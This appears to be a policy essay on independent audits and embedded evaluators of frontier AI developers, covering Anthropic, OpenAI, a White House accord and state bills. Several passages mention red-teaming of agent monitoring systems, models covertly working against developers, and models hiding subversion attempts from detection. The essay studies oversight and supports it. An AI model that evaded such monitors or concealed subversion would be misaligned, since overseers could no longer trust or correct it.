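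Anthropic accepts the principle that evaluators should be funded independently but has not followed it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better, and that it would pay Accenture directly because neither exists yet. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

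Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, it would come to $200 million a year, well under 1% of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could afford to lose the contract. But Faculty, the specialist business within Accenture that leads the work and whose staff will make the judgements, could depend on it far more heavily.

Cooling-off periods delay moves between auditor and company, so staff have less reason to please a future employer. The objection is that few people can do this work. A one-year wait after leaving a developer would deprive evaluators of the people who know best where that developer's problems are. A narrower rule could let former employees explain how the company works but keep them from judging projects they worked on.

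Accreditation would help buyers who cannot judge auditors themselves. But an accreditor needs a standard to assess auditors against, and Anthropic acknowledges that no standard yet covers what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Requirements written too early could also favour large audit firms with compliance departments over small research groups that are better at finding faults.

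Desai asks who audits the AI auditors. An inspector like the PCAOB could repeat a sample of audits, or plant known faults and see which auditors find them. That would measure auditors' error rate, which no other remedy here does. However, the inspector would need access to the same secrets and scarce experts as the auditors, and it could work only if companies were required to give it access.

Making auditors liable for careless reports would give them a reason to look harder, at least where ordinary errors are concerned. But the catastrophes that worry frontier developers could cause more damage than an audit firm could cover with everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit would add little incentive. Auditors might also protect themselves by writing vague conclusions or refusing the work.

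Some researchers test models without an invitation, and companies' terms of service may forbid such testing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for good-faith safety work. This would protect auditors whom no company chose or paid. However, an attacker can claim to be a researcher, and companies may not be able to tell the two apart from logs alone. Legal protection also doesn't give researchers any more access than a customer has.

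### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with "employee-like access". The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

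Under Anthropic's criteria, its evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong. They should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR can meet the financial condition more easily than most because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It still relies on AI companies for model access and tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models.

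METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

Under the agreement, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent removal because readers can see where they have to rely on METR's word, though they still have to do so on the central points. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's are very uncertain how to put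 it together. Another expert might therefore have interpreted the same evidence differently, and outsiders cannot check METR's interpretation against the evidence.

An earlier report, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, withheld much less information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and approved which private information METR could disclose. METR said that the redacted information was not important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The difference may be due to the subject, since methods of speeding up research are among a developer's most valuable secrets. If so, deep access will produce the least public evidence on the subjects where competitors could learn the most.

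In May, METR (2026) publicly criticised part of an Anthropic risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusion about the danger of models automating research. Anthropic planned changes, and METR published an updated review alongside the original and explained the differences. METR staff have also found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, after about three weeks of attacks on each. These cases are fairly good evidence that METR will report faults, although they can't show what it might have left out to keep its access.

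Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Six people each reading 100 transcripts a day would read 150,000 in 250 working days, or about 0.03% of the 481 million that Anthropic searched after its security incidents. Evaluators will use software to choose what to read, so they need to know how much that software misses.

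An auditor's authority is harder to establish by agreement. Bank supervisors get their powers from the law, so a bank cannot dismiss them. Even they miss things, as when JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on trades run from London while dozens of federal examiners were working inside the bank.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September 2026 to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models.

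| Assessor | Task | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up research | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can redact; extra rules on what employees tell Apollo |
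| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records | OpenAI can redact and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; a handful of models, at least one of them internal | OpenAI can redact; no results on internal-only models |
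| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Models' internal activity | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

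Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, but the ban on publishing results about internal-only models may matter more. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release, and that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. If Transluce finds a serious fault in an internal model, the board committee will learn of it, but customers and the public will not.

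Apollo's terms contain a different restriction, which bars it from publishing what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If they do not, and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule guards against gossip and misunderstanding, but it also limits what Apollo can publish from interviews, which are most useful for learning things that nobody wrote down.

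OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect what they can judge. It will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess.

METR chooses its own priorities, searches and experiments, but this first phase covers only one training run. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contracting for OpenAI, since its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is evidence of Goodfire's independence. But if an assessor's shareholders can hope for a later offer from the company it assesses, that hope could influence its judgement in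 a way that rules on audit fees would not catch.

Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks both run into 2027, so these agreements cannot yet be judged by their reports. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary invitation to them, but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce expects a follow-up with broader access in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

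### The White House accord and its predecessor

OpenAI presents its agreements as a way to keep its promises under the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The accord describes four layers of control for frontier models: the company's internal controls, internal monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that the accord was described as "morally binding", meaning that no court will enforce it.

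The text does not define independence, so Accenture, which Anthropic pays, and Transluce, which takes no payment, could both satisfy the third layer. It also lets a company choose between an auditor and an evaluator. An evaluator, unlike an auditor, can publish a study without concluding whether the company passed or failed. A company could therefore invite a friendly evaluator to study a single question for a few weeks and still say it had kept its commitment.

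Desai calls the accord's treatment of independent assessment a giant loophole. Desai's firm would gain from a stricter rule, but the gap exists regardless. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering turning the voluntary accord into binding regulation.

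The voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023 give some idea of what to expect. There were eight, including outside testing of models and protection of model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The average for model weight security was 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

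These scores measure disclosure, and a company may guard its weights well without saying how, partly because details could help thieves. But a promise that nobody can check gives outsiders no assurance, and the researchers concluded that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments in a form others can verify. The signatories of the 2026 accord could easily do this by publishing each assessor's contract, or at least its terms on payment, access and redaction. Transluce has already promised to document its conditions using AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum.

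### What states have required or proposed

Illinois has gone further than the accord. Its SB 315 requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor must judge whether the developer is in "substantial compliance", and the public gets a redacted version of the result.

The word "substantial" will need careful interpretation. Suppose a developer has promised to monitor all of its agents, and the auditor finds that the monitors were running for 97% of the agents' work. Even if that counts as substantial, the missing 3% could contain the cases that matter most, since monitors were off during OpenAI's most serious incident. An overall judgement alone would hide this. If the auditor also listed each failure and the share of work it affected, readers could decide for themselves.

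The audit criteria are another weak point, because laws of this kind let developers write much of their own safety policy. A developer might make its policy vaguer before the first audit. Regulators could discourage this by comparing successive versions and asking why any commitments were removed. Illinois could also borrow a term from METR's agreement and require every public report to state whether its conclusions depend on anything the developer redacted.

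California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injury or damage. Certification would be voluntary, but this protection would give companies a strong reason to seek it. They would also have a reason to choose the most lenient certifier, and an injured person would find it harder to win a case against a certified company even if its certifier had been careless. The scheme therefore depends on how readily the state would withdraw a bad certifier's designation. Virginia's HB 797, from 2026, takes up a similar idea of independent verification organisations.

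California's AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain AI audits, and would give the public a way to report their misconduct. Enrolment would make it harder for a firm with a record of poor work to find new clients unaware of that record, though it would not prove that an auditor was competent.

### Federal bills and Britain's roadmap

Congress had not required audits of frontier developers by early December 2026, and the bills before it differ on who should assess them. The VET AI Act, which senators first introduced in 2024, would direct NIST to write voluntary guidelines for assurance by companies and outside assessors. The guidelines would help fill the gap in criteria but would not require anyone to commission an audit. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would instead require developers of advanced systems to take part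 in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A government tester does not rely on developers for business, though it may answer to politicians who want the industry to grow.

Britain is trying to build an auditing profession first. In its 2025 roadmap, the government compared certifying individual practitioners, certifying their methods and accrediting the firms that employ them. It favoured certifying practitioners, but considered the field too young to start certifying them immediately. The first steps are a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills auditors need, and guidance on what information companies should share with them. The government also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods. Starting with the profession makes sense if standards are missing, but the code is voluntary, and the firms that most need it have little reason to sign.

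### Cost, scarcity and false comfort

Supporters say outside assessors are the only practical way to check promises about information that companies cannot publish. A developer may have good reasons to keep its training methods secret, and an assessor can examine the evidence and report a conclusion without revealing them. Outside criticism can also lead a company to correct what it has published, as Anthropic planned to do after METR reviewed its risk report.

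Cost should not be a serious obstacle for the largest developers. An audit at the cheapest AI Assurance Level would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, far less than training a frontier model. But the same fee could exceed the yearly profit of a small company that builds a scan-triage tool, so rules written for frontier developers would not suit every AI supplier.

The shortage of qualified auditors is harder to overcome. If ten developers each needed a resident team of six, they would need 60 people who understand frontier models, can keep secrets and have no close ties to the company they audit. The developers compete to hire the same people. Each extra rule on independence shrinks the pool further, at least until training programmes produce more auditors. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has warned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter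 as well as access.

Assessors can also create security risks. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, attackers probed its public systems. METR believes no sensitive information was reached in either. But attackers who want a developer's secrets may find a small nonprofit easier to breach than the developer, so every team with deep access needs security that matches its level of access.

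Critics worry most about false comfort. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) itself warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Customers may also misunderstand what the evaluators studied. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on models in training and internal use, so a hospital group that buys a booking assistant built on one of those models could not infer from the assessments how often the assistant cancels the wrong appointment.

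Apollo's approach of testing a developer's specific safety claims is the most promising of these arrangements for measurable assurance. One of the four claims it will examine at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. The claim is currently stated without a measure, threshold or level of confidence. Suppose Apollo searched a random sample of three million internal sessions and found no real attempts, and the same search caught half of the attempts Apollo had planted. Apollo could then conclude with 95% confidence that the rate for that period was below two attempts per million sessions, using the rule for clean tests and treating the 50% detection rate as exact. This figure would hold only if real attempts were as easy to spot as the planted ones, which is the hardest thing to establish when a model may be trying to hide them.
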